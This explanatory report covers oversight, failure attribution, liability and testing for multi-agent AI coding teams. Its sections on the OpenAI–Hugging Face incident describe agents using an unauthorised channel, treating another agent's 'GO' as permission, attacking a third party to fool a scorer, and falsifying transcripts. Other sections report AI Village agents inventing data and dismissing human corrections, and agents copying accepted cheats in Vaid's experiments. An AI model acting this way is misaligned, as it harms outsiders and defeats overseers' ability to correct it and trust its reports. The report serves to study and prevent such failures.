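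Agents shouldn't be able to read the overseers' log at all. In Vaid's experiments, agents learned to cheat from a record of submissions that a reviewer had rejected.

### Choosing what people read

If each of the five agents sends 40 messages per feature and the shop builds 50 features a day, they send 5 × 40 × 50 = 10,000 messages a day. Reading them all at one minute each would take about 167 hours, which would require 34 people if each can read carefully for five hours a day. A reviewer would also need more than a minute to judge a payment design.

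Sorting by risk lets reviewers spend longer on fewer messages. Reid and colleagues would let automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and keep human review for those that are high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or uncertain. The figures below are invented to show the effect.

| Messages | Number a day | Share people read | Minutes each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could move money, widen permissions or affect outsiders | 100 | All | 5 | 8.3 |
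| Change requirements or designs | 400 | 10% | 3 | 2.0 |
| Routine | 9,500 | 1% | 1 | 1.6 |

Reviewers would now read 235 messages in about 12 hours, which three people could manage with some time to spare. But nobody would read the other 9,765, and software would choose which messages to leave out. If it sorted a dangerous message into the routine group, there would be only a 1% chance that a person would see it.

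The sample is much better at finding faults that recur. If the same fault appears in m routine messages, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is about 1 − 0.99ᵐ, which is 1% for a single message and 63% for 100. Sampling can therefore show that the sorting rules often go wrong, but it can't be relied on to stop one bad payment.

Reviewers who read messages one at a time also miss faults that appear only when the messages are compared. A reviewer could approve the new reference numbers in the morning and the retry rule in the afternoon without noticing that they conflict. For a few features each day, someone should read all 200 messages from the request to the release. Search and summary tools make this faster, but a summary may omit an important detail.

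### How to tell that review has become a formality

People who approve a long run of correct work tend to stop checking it. Reid and colleagues attribute this to automation bias, which leads reviewers to trust a system's output too much, and to fatigue from repeated requests. Both can develop long before anything visibly goes wrong.

The shop can look for signs in its approval records. If reviewers clear the 100 high-risk messages in 50 minutes, they are spending 30 seconds on each instead of five minutes. Other signs are a growing queue, reviewers who almost never reject or escalate anything, and a reviewer who can't explain afterwards why a feature went ahead. A low rejection rate is ambiguous, since the agents may be doing good work.

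Planted errors help to measure how many mistakes reviewers miss. Suppose the shop slips 20 known mistakes into the high-risk messages over a month, with software ready to remove them before any agent acts on them. If reviewers catch 14, their detection rate is 70%. If they also caught 14 real errors that month, and real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, there were probably about 20 real errors (14 ÷ 0.7), of which six got through. Twenty is a small sample, so the true rate could plausibly lie between 46% and 88%. Reid and colleagues also suggest giving reviewers past cases with plenty of time to check them, then comparing the results with what they catch under their normal load. A large gap would suggest that reviewers are overworked rather than unskilled.

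To prevent overwork, Reid and colleagues want each organisation to set a maximum load per reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the organisation would slow or pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. Reid and colleagues also suggest leaving some decisions entirely to people, so that reviewers keep the skills they need to judge the rest. The limit on reviewers' load could mean that the shop builds 30 features on a day when it had planned 50, and a manager with a deadline would be tempted to raise the limit instead.

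### A correction that agents ignored

Overseers need to be able to change what happens next, as well as read the agents' messages. In the AI Village, visitors repeatedly told four agents that their list of 93 contacts didn't exist, but the agents trusted an empty file with the list's name and kept searching.

The *Season 2 Recap* by AI Digest, which runs the Village, says that OpenAI's o3 invented a budget and a phone while planning the agents' event, before it made up the list. During the search, Claude Opus tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the helpdesk.

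The agents also saved the belief in their memory files, which carried it from one day to the next. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a timeline with an AI-written summary, adds that o3 reported digital fingerprints for files that didn't exist. Such details would make a false record look more convincing than an honest note that the list was missing. About ten days later, an organiser had to tell the agents that some lost sign-ups they remembered had never existed either. The organiser thought one agent had made up the story and all of them had then saved it.

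Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes a similar Village incident in which agents took a human correction as gaslighting. They had logs of themselves searching for a document and discussing it, and they treated those logs as evidence that the document existed. Kozobarich also observed that the agents kept exhaustive records but rarely consulted them. More logging would therefore have done little unless someone had used the logs.

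Reid and colleagues point out that a label showing who created the contact list, and from what source, would have distinguished it from a real export. They also think that a readable record of changes to shared files would have exposed it as odd. A format check that required at least one name would have rejected it on the first day. After that, someone needed the authority to pause all four agents, delete the file and correct each agent's memory. The visitors could only post in the chat, where their correction competed with the agents' own messages.

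### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI staff had the power to stop their agents in the summer of 2026. The company was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two of the evaluation organisation's staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through an unplanned channel. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how to fool the automated scorer.

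Agents also treated messages from other agents as permission. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent paused after noting that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. Some agents refused to take part, but their refusals didn't stop the others.

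The technical report that OpenAI published in August shows how many chances people had to intervene.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the unplanned channel, and cases of forbidden internet access | The channel's importance was still not apparent to the leaders handling the July outage |
| June 27 | A security alert, which responders traced to the test and the channel | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
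| July 5 | After an outage, evidence that someone had taken administrator control of an internal service | They took the service offline, fixed known weaknesses and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face's announcement of an intrusion | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its own data |
| July 19–20 | Another security alert | They began stopping the tests on July 19 and linked them to the intrusion the next day |

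Containment began 22 days after the June alert and six days after the end of the attack on Hugging Face, which ran from July 11 to 13. The response to that alert is the clearest failure of governance in the sequence, because the monitoring tool worked and responders found the right test, but they let it continue. They may not have known what another team had seen in May. The July repair dealt with the damaged service, but the agents were communicating again within days. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that the company first understood the incident mainly as a security issue, and only later as the result of models using unacceptable means to solve hard tasks.

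Some employees may have seen the wider problem earlier. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees had told executives that new models lacked appropriate monitoring during testing. According to the Times, the executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to keep releases on schedule.

OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to the models looking for ways to cheat, rarely giving up on impossible tasks, communicating without authorisation and adopting one another's goals. It says another factor was that the tests ran without the safeguards it uses for customers. In its later experiments, the production instructions and harness could make models more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure. It also found that its automatic reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous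 actions, and that its current monitoring of chains of thought would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. These results suggest that the safeguards would have helped, but OpenAI already knew about the incident when it improved that monitoring. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and nobody stopped the test on June 27. OpenAI accepts that weak escalation contributed, and that some early signals should have led to a faster response.

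The record was almost too large to read afterwards. Reading 70,000 messages at one minute each would take about 1,170 hours, and METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They also had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They gave most of the reading to AI agents, whose errors they sometimes didn't notice for a while. One agent missed a large amount of data, and others tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. Spot checks were slow because individual messages made little sense without their context.

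METR estimated that agents had also deliberately falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, all in small experiments that were easy to spot. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Protecting those logs depends on collecting them where agents can't change them.

OpenAI has since begun paging staff at any hour for the most severe alerts, and it expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, uncertainty on June 27 would have been a reason to stop the test. The company is also specifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, and is building software to end tests when nobody answers.

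The shop could adopt the same rule for its refund team. If the staff engineer found agents exchanging notes about payments through an unlisted file, the engineer would pause the release unless someone could show within half an hour that the notes were harmless. Most of these pauses would probably be unnecessary, and the shop would have to accept late features without blaming the engineer.

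## Assigning responsibility for code written by agent teams

When code from an agent team causes harm, pausing the release prevents further harm, but someone still has to find out which agent introduced the defect, which person approved the code, and which organisation must pay. The shop needs the first answer to fix the agent team and the second to fix its review process. An injured customer mostly needs to know who must pay, and can often find out without identifying the agent or the approver, because the customer dealt with the shop and not with the engineer agent.

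### Why the faulty agent can be hard to find

Reid and colleagues give three reasons why a search for the responsible agent can fail. Part of the record may be missing. Investigators may be unable to tell which step was decisive, even with a complete record. Or there may be no decisive step, because several reasonable actions together caused the harm, as with the double refunds.

Incomplete records make it harder to identify which agent caused a failure, and at which step. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs and had language models look for the responsible agent and step. With full records, the best method that only read the records named the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. When the researchers removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system, leaving only the outputs, those figures fell to 54% and 17%.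 The shop should therefore log what each agent received as well as what it wrote.

Reid and colleagues think better record keeping would also let investigators find the decisive step. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) is less hopeful, because a complete record can support several explanations. One agent may make a planning error, another may act sensibly on the faulty plan, and a third may expose the problem by running a test. An investigator who blames the last visible error would then miss the planning error that caused it.

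### How well software names the agent and the step

Research on automating the search for the agent that caused a failure began with Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Their Who&When dataset contains 184 failures from 127 agent systems. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and step, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

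The labels follow a definition that most later work has kept. An agent's action in a failed run is a decisive error if replacing it with a correct one, and letting the rest of the run adjust, would make the run succeed. If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest is treated as responsible for the failure. The best results in 2025 were 53.5% accuracy in identifying the responsible agent and only 14.2% in identifying the step.

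The strongest results since then come from methods that reconstruct how information moved between agents. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first maps which steps used the output of which earlier steps. It then marks suspicious steps, traces their sources and effects, and uses a model to judge whether a correct action at each point would have made the run succeed. In one example, it correctly traced a wrong count at step 19 to step 16, where an agent had overlooked a film in a table of rankings that another agent fetched at step 12.

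*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) works backwards from the final result, following handoffs and distinctive numbers or phrases that recur across agents. This reduces how much the model has to read.

| Test | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 184 failures | Zhang and colleagues, best results | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When | Luo and colleagues, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.6% | 46.2% |
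| Who&When | Deng and colleagues, with GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text runs with planted errors | Deng and colleagues, with GLM-5.2 | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| LongRCA, 1,140 runs averaging 156 steps | Luo and colleagues, with GLM-5.3-Flash | 52.3% | 23.6% |

The 80.3% is a poor guide to ordinary failures. Using the same model, a simple method that reads the whole record at once found 69.7% of the planted errors but only 17.9% of the natural ones in Who&When. The LongRCA result is probably closer to what the shop could expect from a long job. Luo and colleagues also gave the model the correct answer to each Who&When task, which an investigator may not have. They withheld the answers for LongRCA.

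Software can therefore narrow a search, but at these rates nobody should discipline a person or settle a claim based on its output alone. Investigators also need to look beyond the code because, according to *TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026), coding agents' failures often follow from a single early mistake, such as misunderstood requirements.

### When several agents share the cause

Which agent gets the blame for the double refunds depends on how a decisive error is defined. Correcting either the architect agent's reference numbers or the engineer agent's retry rule would have prevented them. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the architect agent is to blame because it acted first. Chen and colleagues instead blame a later agent if its job was to catch the mistake and it failed to. Under their rule, the tester agent would be to blame if its instructions included testing how the code handles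 a slow payment company. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that such answers can all be valid, and that methods should return several candidates with reasons.

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, grade each agent's involvement instead of choosing one culprit. Let X be a smallest set of actions that would have had to change to prevent the harm, and W the set of other facts that the analysis has to hold fixed. The grade is 1/(|X| + |W|). Changing either the architect agent's action or the engineer agent's action alone would have prevented the double refunds, so each agent's grade is 1/(1 + 0) = 1. If two agents had each sent an order that was enough to cause the harm by itself, both orders would have had to change, and each agent would get 1/2. Each grade measures an agent's involvement, not its share of a total, so the grades don't have to add up to 1.

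A high grade doesn't establish fault. Du and Chen borrow four tests from the law of negligence: whether the agent had a duty, whether it broke that duty, whether the breach made a difference, and what harm followed. Neither the architect agent nor the engineer agent broke a written duty, so neither was at fault, although both were involved. If the shop had required every retry to reuse the original reference number, the engineer agent would have been at fault.

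In one experiment, a planner, three solvers, an aggregator and a verifier worked on school mathematics problems with planted faults. The aggregator was responsible for combining the solvers' answers properly. In 138 of 145 failures, a solver and the aggregator caused the wrong answer together, so a method that names only one culprit can't describe those failures correctly. In a separate simulation of robot accidents, language models asked to assign blame always named someone, even when nobody was at fault and "NONE" was a permitted answer.

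Du and Chen's method performed far better, but they measured it against answers calculated from similar rules about duty and cause, and the language models were old. In practice, the method also needs all influence between agents to pass through a signed record, and it can repeat a run exactly only if the operator controls the model. The shop rents its models, so it could only estimate how often a change would have prevented the harm. Someone also has to write the duties, and when Du and Chen changed only the standard of conduct, the finding of fault changed in 69.8% of cases.

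*CARE* (2026), which covers customer-service agents in live use, describes a routine the shop could adopt without the full method. For each confirmed failure, the operator collects the agent's actions, tool results, instructions and any recent changes to them. The operator then repeats the run where possible, changing the model, the instructions or the tools one at a time. If no single cause emerges, the operator leaves the case labeled "multi-cause or unknown", which stops a team from retraining an agent to work around a broken tool.

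### What goes wrong in agents' code

Coding agents seem to fail mostly by missing how parts of a program fit together. *LoLBench* (2026) examined the failures of 28 coding agents on large software systems. Trouble finding the right code accounted for 30.9 units of failure on average, compared with 25.3 for trouble editing it, and was the largest source of failure for 19 of the 28 agents. The double refunds fit this pattern, since each file looked sensible by itself. But the study counted tasks that the agents failed, so it doesn't measure how many defects pass every test and reach customers.

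People don't review all of this code either. At firms that let changes reach live systems on automated checks alone, a release may have no human approver to identify afterwards.

### Signing for a release

The shop can make its code traceable with five steps, most of which software can enforce.

1. Each agent submits changes under its own identity and signs them with its own cryptographic key. A typed name isn't enough, because Git, the usual tool for tracking changes to code, accepts any name.
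2. Each change carries its origin, including the requirement and task behind it, the model version, the agent's instructions, what the agent read, and any outside code it used.
3. Someone other than the code's author supplies the tests and works from the approved requirements. Tests that an agent derives from the finished code tend to confirm whatever the code already does. For the refund service, the head of payments would approve the amounts to test.
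4. A named person signs one exact version of the code, together with its test results. Any later change cancels the signature.
5. The release software refuses a version without a valid signature and keeps the record where no agent can edit it.

A signature can also put the blame on someone who had no real chance to prevent the fault, such as a staff engineer who has to approve 40 releases in one morning. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) uses Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for people who absorb liability in this way.

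To avoid this, the shop can limit the number of releases per reviewer, record what the reviewer saw, and let the reviewer refuse without penalty. It can also define what the signature covers. The staff engineer could answer for whether the review followed the procedure, and the head of payments for the refund rules. Reid and colleagues suggest allocating such roles in advance, so that accountability doesn't depend on finding one decisive actor later.

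### Rules in open-source projects and companies

Open-source projects had to decide early who is responsible for AI-written code because they take code from strangers. The Linux kernel's documentation on AI coding assistants forbids agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line that every contribution needs. That line certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code, and only a human may add it. The person who signs must also review the code and take full responsibility for it. An "Assisted-by" line names the AI tool and its version.

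The kernel's rule separates the tool's contribution from the person's sign-off, and the shop could copy it almost unchanged. But the sign-off certifies that the person has the right to submit the code, not that the code works, so the shop would need its own statement about tests and review.

Other projects have been stricter. Gentoo, a Linux distribution, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024, and QEMU, which makes software for running virtual computers, decided in 2025 to decline them. QEMU's main concern was whether contributors could honestly certify the origin of such code. Both rules depend largely on contributors' honesty, because reviewers can't reliably recognise AI-written code.

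Companies have also tightened their rules after failures. Reid and colleagues mention a Replit coding agent that deleted a customer's live database in 2025. In response, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and live databases, easier restoration of lost data, and a mode that let the agent plan without changing code. The separation is the strongest of these measures because it doesn't depend on the agent obeying an instruction. These changes made a repeat less likely but did not settle who should pay for such a loss.

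### Product liability and cybersecurity law in the EU

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. The maker of a product is strictly liable for defects, so an injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. Member states must write the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and it covers products that reach the market or enter service after that date. *Legal framework for AI agent liability remains undefined*, an unsigned briefing for lawyers, notes that it is still unclear how courts will apply such rules to agents' failures.

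A claimant would only need to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, without identifying the faulty agent. Under the directive, a court can order the maker to disclose evidence once a claim looks plausible, and it must presume a defect if the maker fails to comply. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A company that deleted its agents' records could therefore lose a case it might otherwise have won.

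But private individuals can claim compensation under the directive only for death, injury, damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss. If the shop's app wiped a customer's family photos, the customer might have a claim. The directive wouldn't cover the shop's loss from double refunds or a customer's loss from a refund that never arrived.

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security duties for software and connected devices sold in the EU, whether a person or an agent wrote the code. As adopted in 2024, it requires makers to report actively exploited flaws from September 11, 2026, and to send a first warning within 24 hours. Most other duties apply from December 11, 2027, including secure design, security updates and a list of the software's components. Regulators can fine makers that don't comply, but the Act doesn't itself create a right to compensation.

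The refund service probably falls outside the Act while the shop uses it only on its own website. If the shop sold the service to other retailers as software to install, it would become a manufacturer with these duties, and its record of where each piece of code came from would help it compile the list of components.

The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to prove fault in other cases, but the European Commission withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for liability rules after recent incidents with agents, including harm caused during testing, before a product is on sale.

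### Negligence, contract and the developer of the model

Where no special rule applies, an injured person usually has to rely on contract or negligence. Contract often works better for financial losses. A customer who is owed a refund can claim it under the terms of sale or consumer law, whether or not the agents contributed to the failure. The shop's claim against its AI supplier depends on their contract, which may cap what the supplier pays.

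A customer's shopping agent makes contracts harder to interpret. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit says in *Agentic AI Part II* that the result in the US may depend on how much authority the customer gave the agent and whether the shop could reasonably rely on it. It is also unsettled whether a customer has accepted terms that only the agent read.

In a negligence case, the claimant must show that a company failed to take reasonable care. Law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if the courts consider AI socially useful (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026). Claimants would then have to show fault in a company's testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, while norms for reasonable practice are still emerging. Signed releases and independent tests would help the shop show that it took reasonable care.

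California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Srinivasan, 2026). This keeps the shop from blaming its agents, but it doesn't divide the cost among the shop, the framework's maker and the model's developer. Srinivasan wants lawmakers to require traceability before courts have to improvise.

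The model developer's share of responsibility is the most disputed. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, Just Security, December 2, 2026) argues that essential gaps remain in liability for agents, especially for model developers. Such a gap could arise with the refund service. The model helped write the code but isn't a component of it, so a customer harmed by the code may struggle to sue the developer for a defective part. The developer can also point out that the shop chose the roles, permissions and tests.

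Others think existing law can do more. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that AI mostly fits traditional tort law, the law of compensation for harm. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, Herbosch sees distinctive problems only with complex systems and with systems that benefit third parties, and proposes targeted refinements. Ryan Clarkson, whose law firm has sued AI providers, told Axios that consumer-protection and product-liability law can address much of the problem. Clarkson has a commercial interest in that view.

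Ramakrishnan argues in the Yale Journal on Regulation that the problem is more than a responsibility gap and that simply extending liability would not fully solve it. The threat of lawsuits could discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks that outsiders can't easily find. Ramakrishnan therefore wants regulators or independent experts to check developers' work before harm occurs.

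Herbosch's position seems reasonable for a defect confined to one shop's code, because the shop can be sued and was best placed to prevent the fault. It is weaker for a flaw in a model that thousands of teams use, because each shop's loss might be too small to justify a lawsuit and none of them could repair the model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House nonetheless prefers lawsuits to new rules, although experts say US law may not cover agents that go rogue. Stanciuc also reports that Congress is drafting bills.

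### A missing refund ceiling, with and without records

Suppose the requirements form had no field for the largest automatic refund. The head of customer service asked the shop to pay "small amounts" immediately, but the product manager agent wrote only "pay refunds immediately". None of the other agents added a limit. The staff engineer approved the code, and a week later a fraudster returned an empty box and received $900 for a coat.

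| Agent | Evidence with good records | Evidence without them |
|---|---|---|
| Product manager | The original request, and a note that the agent assumed there was no limit | A deleted chat |
| Architect | The requirements it received, and its stated understanding that any amount was allowed | A design with no limit and no explanation |
| Project manager | A task list with links to the requirements | A task list with no links |
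| Engineer | Signed code with a link to its task | Code from an account that all five agents share |
| Tester | Tests that never went above $20 | A message that all tests passed |

With good records, the shop could add a $50 ceiling to the requirements and repeat the run ten times. If the code included the ceiling in nine of those runs, the missing requirement would be a likely cause. The shop could also repeat only the testing stage with a $900 refund to see whether a wider test would have caught the fault.

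Each person responsible would then have something specific to change. The head of customer service would answer for making a vague request and for the product manager agent's omission. The head of testing would answer for the narrow tests, and the staff engineer for approving a payment service with no stated limit.

Without the records, an investigator would start from the code and probably blame the engineer agent. Either the lead developer or the staff engineer, the only person named on the release, would have to answer for it. The shop might then rewrite the engineer agent's instructions but leave the form unchanged, so the next vague request could cause the same loss.

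The shop bears the $900 loss in both cases unless it catches the fraudster. Good records might help it recover some of the money from a supplier, but only if the supplier's product was at fault and the contract allows a claim. If the fraudster had instead diverted a refund that the shop owed to a real customer, the shop would generally still owe that customer the money, regardless of its records.

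### Whether the team could answer for itself

If no person and no single agent was at fault, the team as a whole might seem responsible. The philosopher Christian List has argued that some groups, such as companies and states, are agents in their own right. In an interview with Franklin and Rachman (2026), in *Q&A*, List says that to be an agent, a system must represent its environment, have goals, and be able to act on its environment to pursue them. A crowd moving through a square doesn't qualify, because it isn't organised in the right way.

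The refund team could arguably meet these conditions while it works. Its documents and code represent the service, the request supplies a goal, and its tools let it act. But agency isn't enough for responsibility. In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Philip Pettit add that a responsible group must face a choice that matters morally, be able to judge the options, and control which one it takes. The team's control is doubtful, since the shop sets its permissions and can shut it down at any time.

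List's strongest reason for taking group agents seriously is the responsibility gap, where harm occurs but nobody can trace it to a particular person. The law fills this gap for companies by holding the company itself liable, even if no employee is. This works partly because a company has assets to lose, and List asks what the equivalent sanction for an AI system would be. The refund team owns nothing and may cease to exist when the job ends.

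The shop is already a group agent with a bank account, and it created the agent team for its own benefit. Holding the shop liable would fill the gap in responsibility without requiring a decision on whether the team is itself an agent. Making the team legally responsible instead could leave customers with a claim against something that can't pay.

That could change if the law let AI systems own assets. In the same interview, Franklin mentions that Argentina's government is considering legal status for companies run by AI. Such a company could compensate people if it held enough money or insurance. But its founders would have a reason to provide as little as possible, so a legislature would have to set the minimum.

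## Testing whether the constraints hold in the whole system

The shop bears most of the cost when its refund service fails, so it has good reason to find failures before customers do. Testing each agent separately will miss some failures, including the double refunds, because the architect agent's reference numbers and the engineer agent's retry rule would each pass. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues more generally that checking components can't replace checking the system, because accidents can come from interactions between parts that all work as designed.

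### How small error rates add up

Mistakes also accumulate when agents pass work down a line. Suppose each of the five agents gets its stage right 98% of the time when it receives correct work. If errors are independent and go uncorrected, the chance that all five stages are right is 0.98⁵, or about 90%. About one feature in ten then contains a mistake, even though each agent scores 98% on its own. Later agents may correct some of these mistakes, but finding out how many requires testing the whole team.

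Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured this effect with ten current models. They built 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests from the histories of 140 open-source projects. The model received each request in a new conversation, along with the code left by the previous request. Hidden tests graded every step, but the model never saw the results. A single model handled each chain, so the study didn't test a team with different roles. But like the engineer agent that receives a design, the model in each conversation started from earlier work and couldn't ask its predecessor about it.

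On average, the models completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of chains. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 67%. If each request succeeded 95% of the time and errors were independent, about 36% of chains (0.95²⁰) would have no mistakes. The observed share with no failed request and no broken test was 39%. Another 12% were completed after later repairs. The models eventually fixed only 14% to 33% of failing tests, and requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often as those that started from clean code.

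When the researchers gave the model only one piece of outside information, that verification had failed, and allowed one repair, chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. But the repairs also increased, by 3 to 9 percentage points, the share of chains in which a working test broke. If the refund team repairs a fault, the shop therefore has to rerun the old tests as well as the one that failed.

### What went wrong in the early frameworks

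In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and their colleagues (2025) developed a classification of team failures that many later studies use. They examined records of runs from seven frameworks, including MetaGPT and ChatDev, and sorted the failures into 14 types under three headings. They then used a language model to label a larger collection, which has grown to 1,642 runs.

| Kind of failure | Share | How it might look in the refund team |
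|---|---|---|
| Design of the system, such as an agent departing from its task | About 44% | The architect agent designs store credit instead of refunds |
| Misalignment between agents, such as not asking for clarification | About 32% | The engineer agent guesses what "small amounts" means |
| Verification of the result | About 24% | The tester agent checks that the code runs, but not how much it pays |

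Some publications give different shares. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), for example, reports 42%, 37% and 21%, which come from an earlier version of the study with just over 200 runs.

The frameworks failed on between 41% and 86.7% of tasks, depending on the framework and the test. These rates are now only of historical interest because the models used are long out of date, but the comparison of designs is more relevant today. MetaGPT, which requires its agents to produce documents, had fewer design and coordination failures than ChatDev but more verification failures.

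The researchers also tried to repair ChatDev. More precise roles raised its success rate on a set of programming tasks from 25.0% to 34.4%, and a different team structure raised it to 40.6%. These percentages match 8, 11 and 13 successes in 32 tasks, so the larger gain amounts to five tasks, and ChatDev still failed more than half.

The classification also assumes that the agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that work for different people and keep information private. Some of the failures it found, such as an agent never discovering that another agent has a capability it needs, are missing from the 2025 list. Others, such as failing to ask for clarification, are on the list but become more acute. Once customers' shopping agents use the refund form, the shop needs tests for these failures too.

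### How team structure changes the spread of errors

A system's structure affects whether one agent's mistake reaches the final result. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team. In independent teams, agents work separately and software joins their answers without comparing them. In centralized teams, an orchestrator checks the other agents' work. In decentralized teams, the agents debate one another, and hybrid teams combine an orchestrator with some direct discussion. Every design had the same tools and computing budget. The study tested 260 combinations of design, model and task set, using models up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

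| Design | Average success on all tasks | Success on software repairs | Error amplification in the run records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 52.2% | 1.0 |
| Independent team | 37.0% | 44.4% | 17.2 |
| Decentralized team | 47.7% | 49.4% | 7.8 |
| Centralized team | 46.3% | 50.6% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid team | 45.2% | 51.1% | 5.1 |

The last column estimates how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the text the agents produced. A value of 17.2 therefore doesn't mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. The researchers report that the rate of failed tasks rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. The averages in the table imply a factor of about 1.2 for independent teams (63.0% ÷ 53.4%) and almost no change for centralized ones. Once the researchers accounted for other measures of coordination, error amplification had no statistically significant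 effect on performance. A central check still looks better than none, but the difference in results is much smaller than the gap between 17.2 and 4.4 suggests.

The kind of task mattered more. Centralized teams did 80.8% better than a single agent at financial analysis, where agents could research separate parts in parallel. At planning, where each step depends on the one before, independent teams did 70% worse. On software repairs, all four kinds of team did slightly worse than one agent. However, each combination covered only 20 tasks, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

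The study's most robust result is that teams add little once a single agent solves more than about 45% of tasks. Current models score well above that level on many coding jobs. The shop should therefore run a single agent through the same tests as its five-agent team. If the single agent does as well, the shop could drop four handoffs and the failures that come with them, though it would still need someone else to check the code.

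Later evidence on structure is more limited. Kim, Gu and colleagues tested their predictions on newer models for only one of the six task sets, web research, where their forecasts of team performance were off by about 6 percentage points on average. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that when teams built applications, the text processed per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams. This measures computing use, so it doesn't show that eight agents make the fewest mistakes.

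Checks can also fail in ways that depend on how the agents are organised. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline whose later agents stated a confident probability without checking whether the earlier agents had found real evidence. In a group whose members criticised one another's answers, the majority persuaded a correct minority to abandon its view. These are individual cases, but both patterns are worth testing for.

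### How an accepted cheat spreads

An agent can copy a teammate's misconduct as well as its mistakes. In Vaid's experiments with a faulty programming test, few agents cheated when working alone, but 94% did after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. The full study has 17 experiments and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. It tested which changes to the shared record or the team chat would stop the copying. The results below are for one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

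| Change in what agents saw | Cheated without the change | Cheated with the change |
|---|---|---|
| One accepted cheat in the record instead of none | 44% | 96% |
| A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| An honest agent's note in the record, explaining why it had stopped | 96% | 93% |
| One honest warning in the team chat, with the cheat unlabelled | 76% | 15% |
| Two honest warnings in the chat, with the cheat unlabelled | 76% | 3% |

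Warnings worked much better before the system accepted the cheat. In a direct comparison, 20% of warned agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record marked it as accepted. The refund team's agents therefore need a quick way to report a bad test, and the software should delay acceptance while someone investigates the report.

Vaid suggests two reasons for the copying. First, agents seem to treat acceptance as permission, and they often cited it in their written reasoning. Second, the record shows them a method that works when every honest solution has failed. The second reason would explain why most agents copied even a cheat marked as rejected in the record.

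Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the new record was empty. Only 32% of agents that had never seen one cheated. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was close to the lower figure, at 39%. Starting each feature in a new conversation may therefore be an easy precaution.

Vaid also planted one cheat in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the code of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but only to 12% if honest agents posted warnings. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The spread of cheating therefore depends on the task as well as the connections between agents, and a clean test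 on one problem is weak evidence that agents will follow the rule on another.

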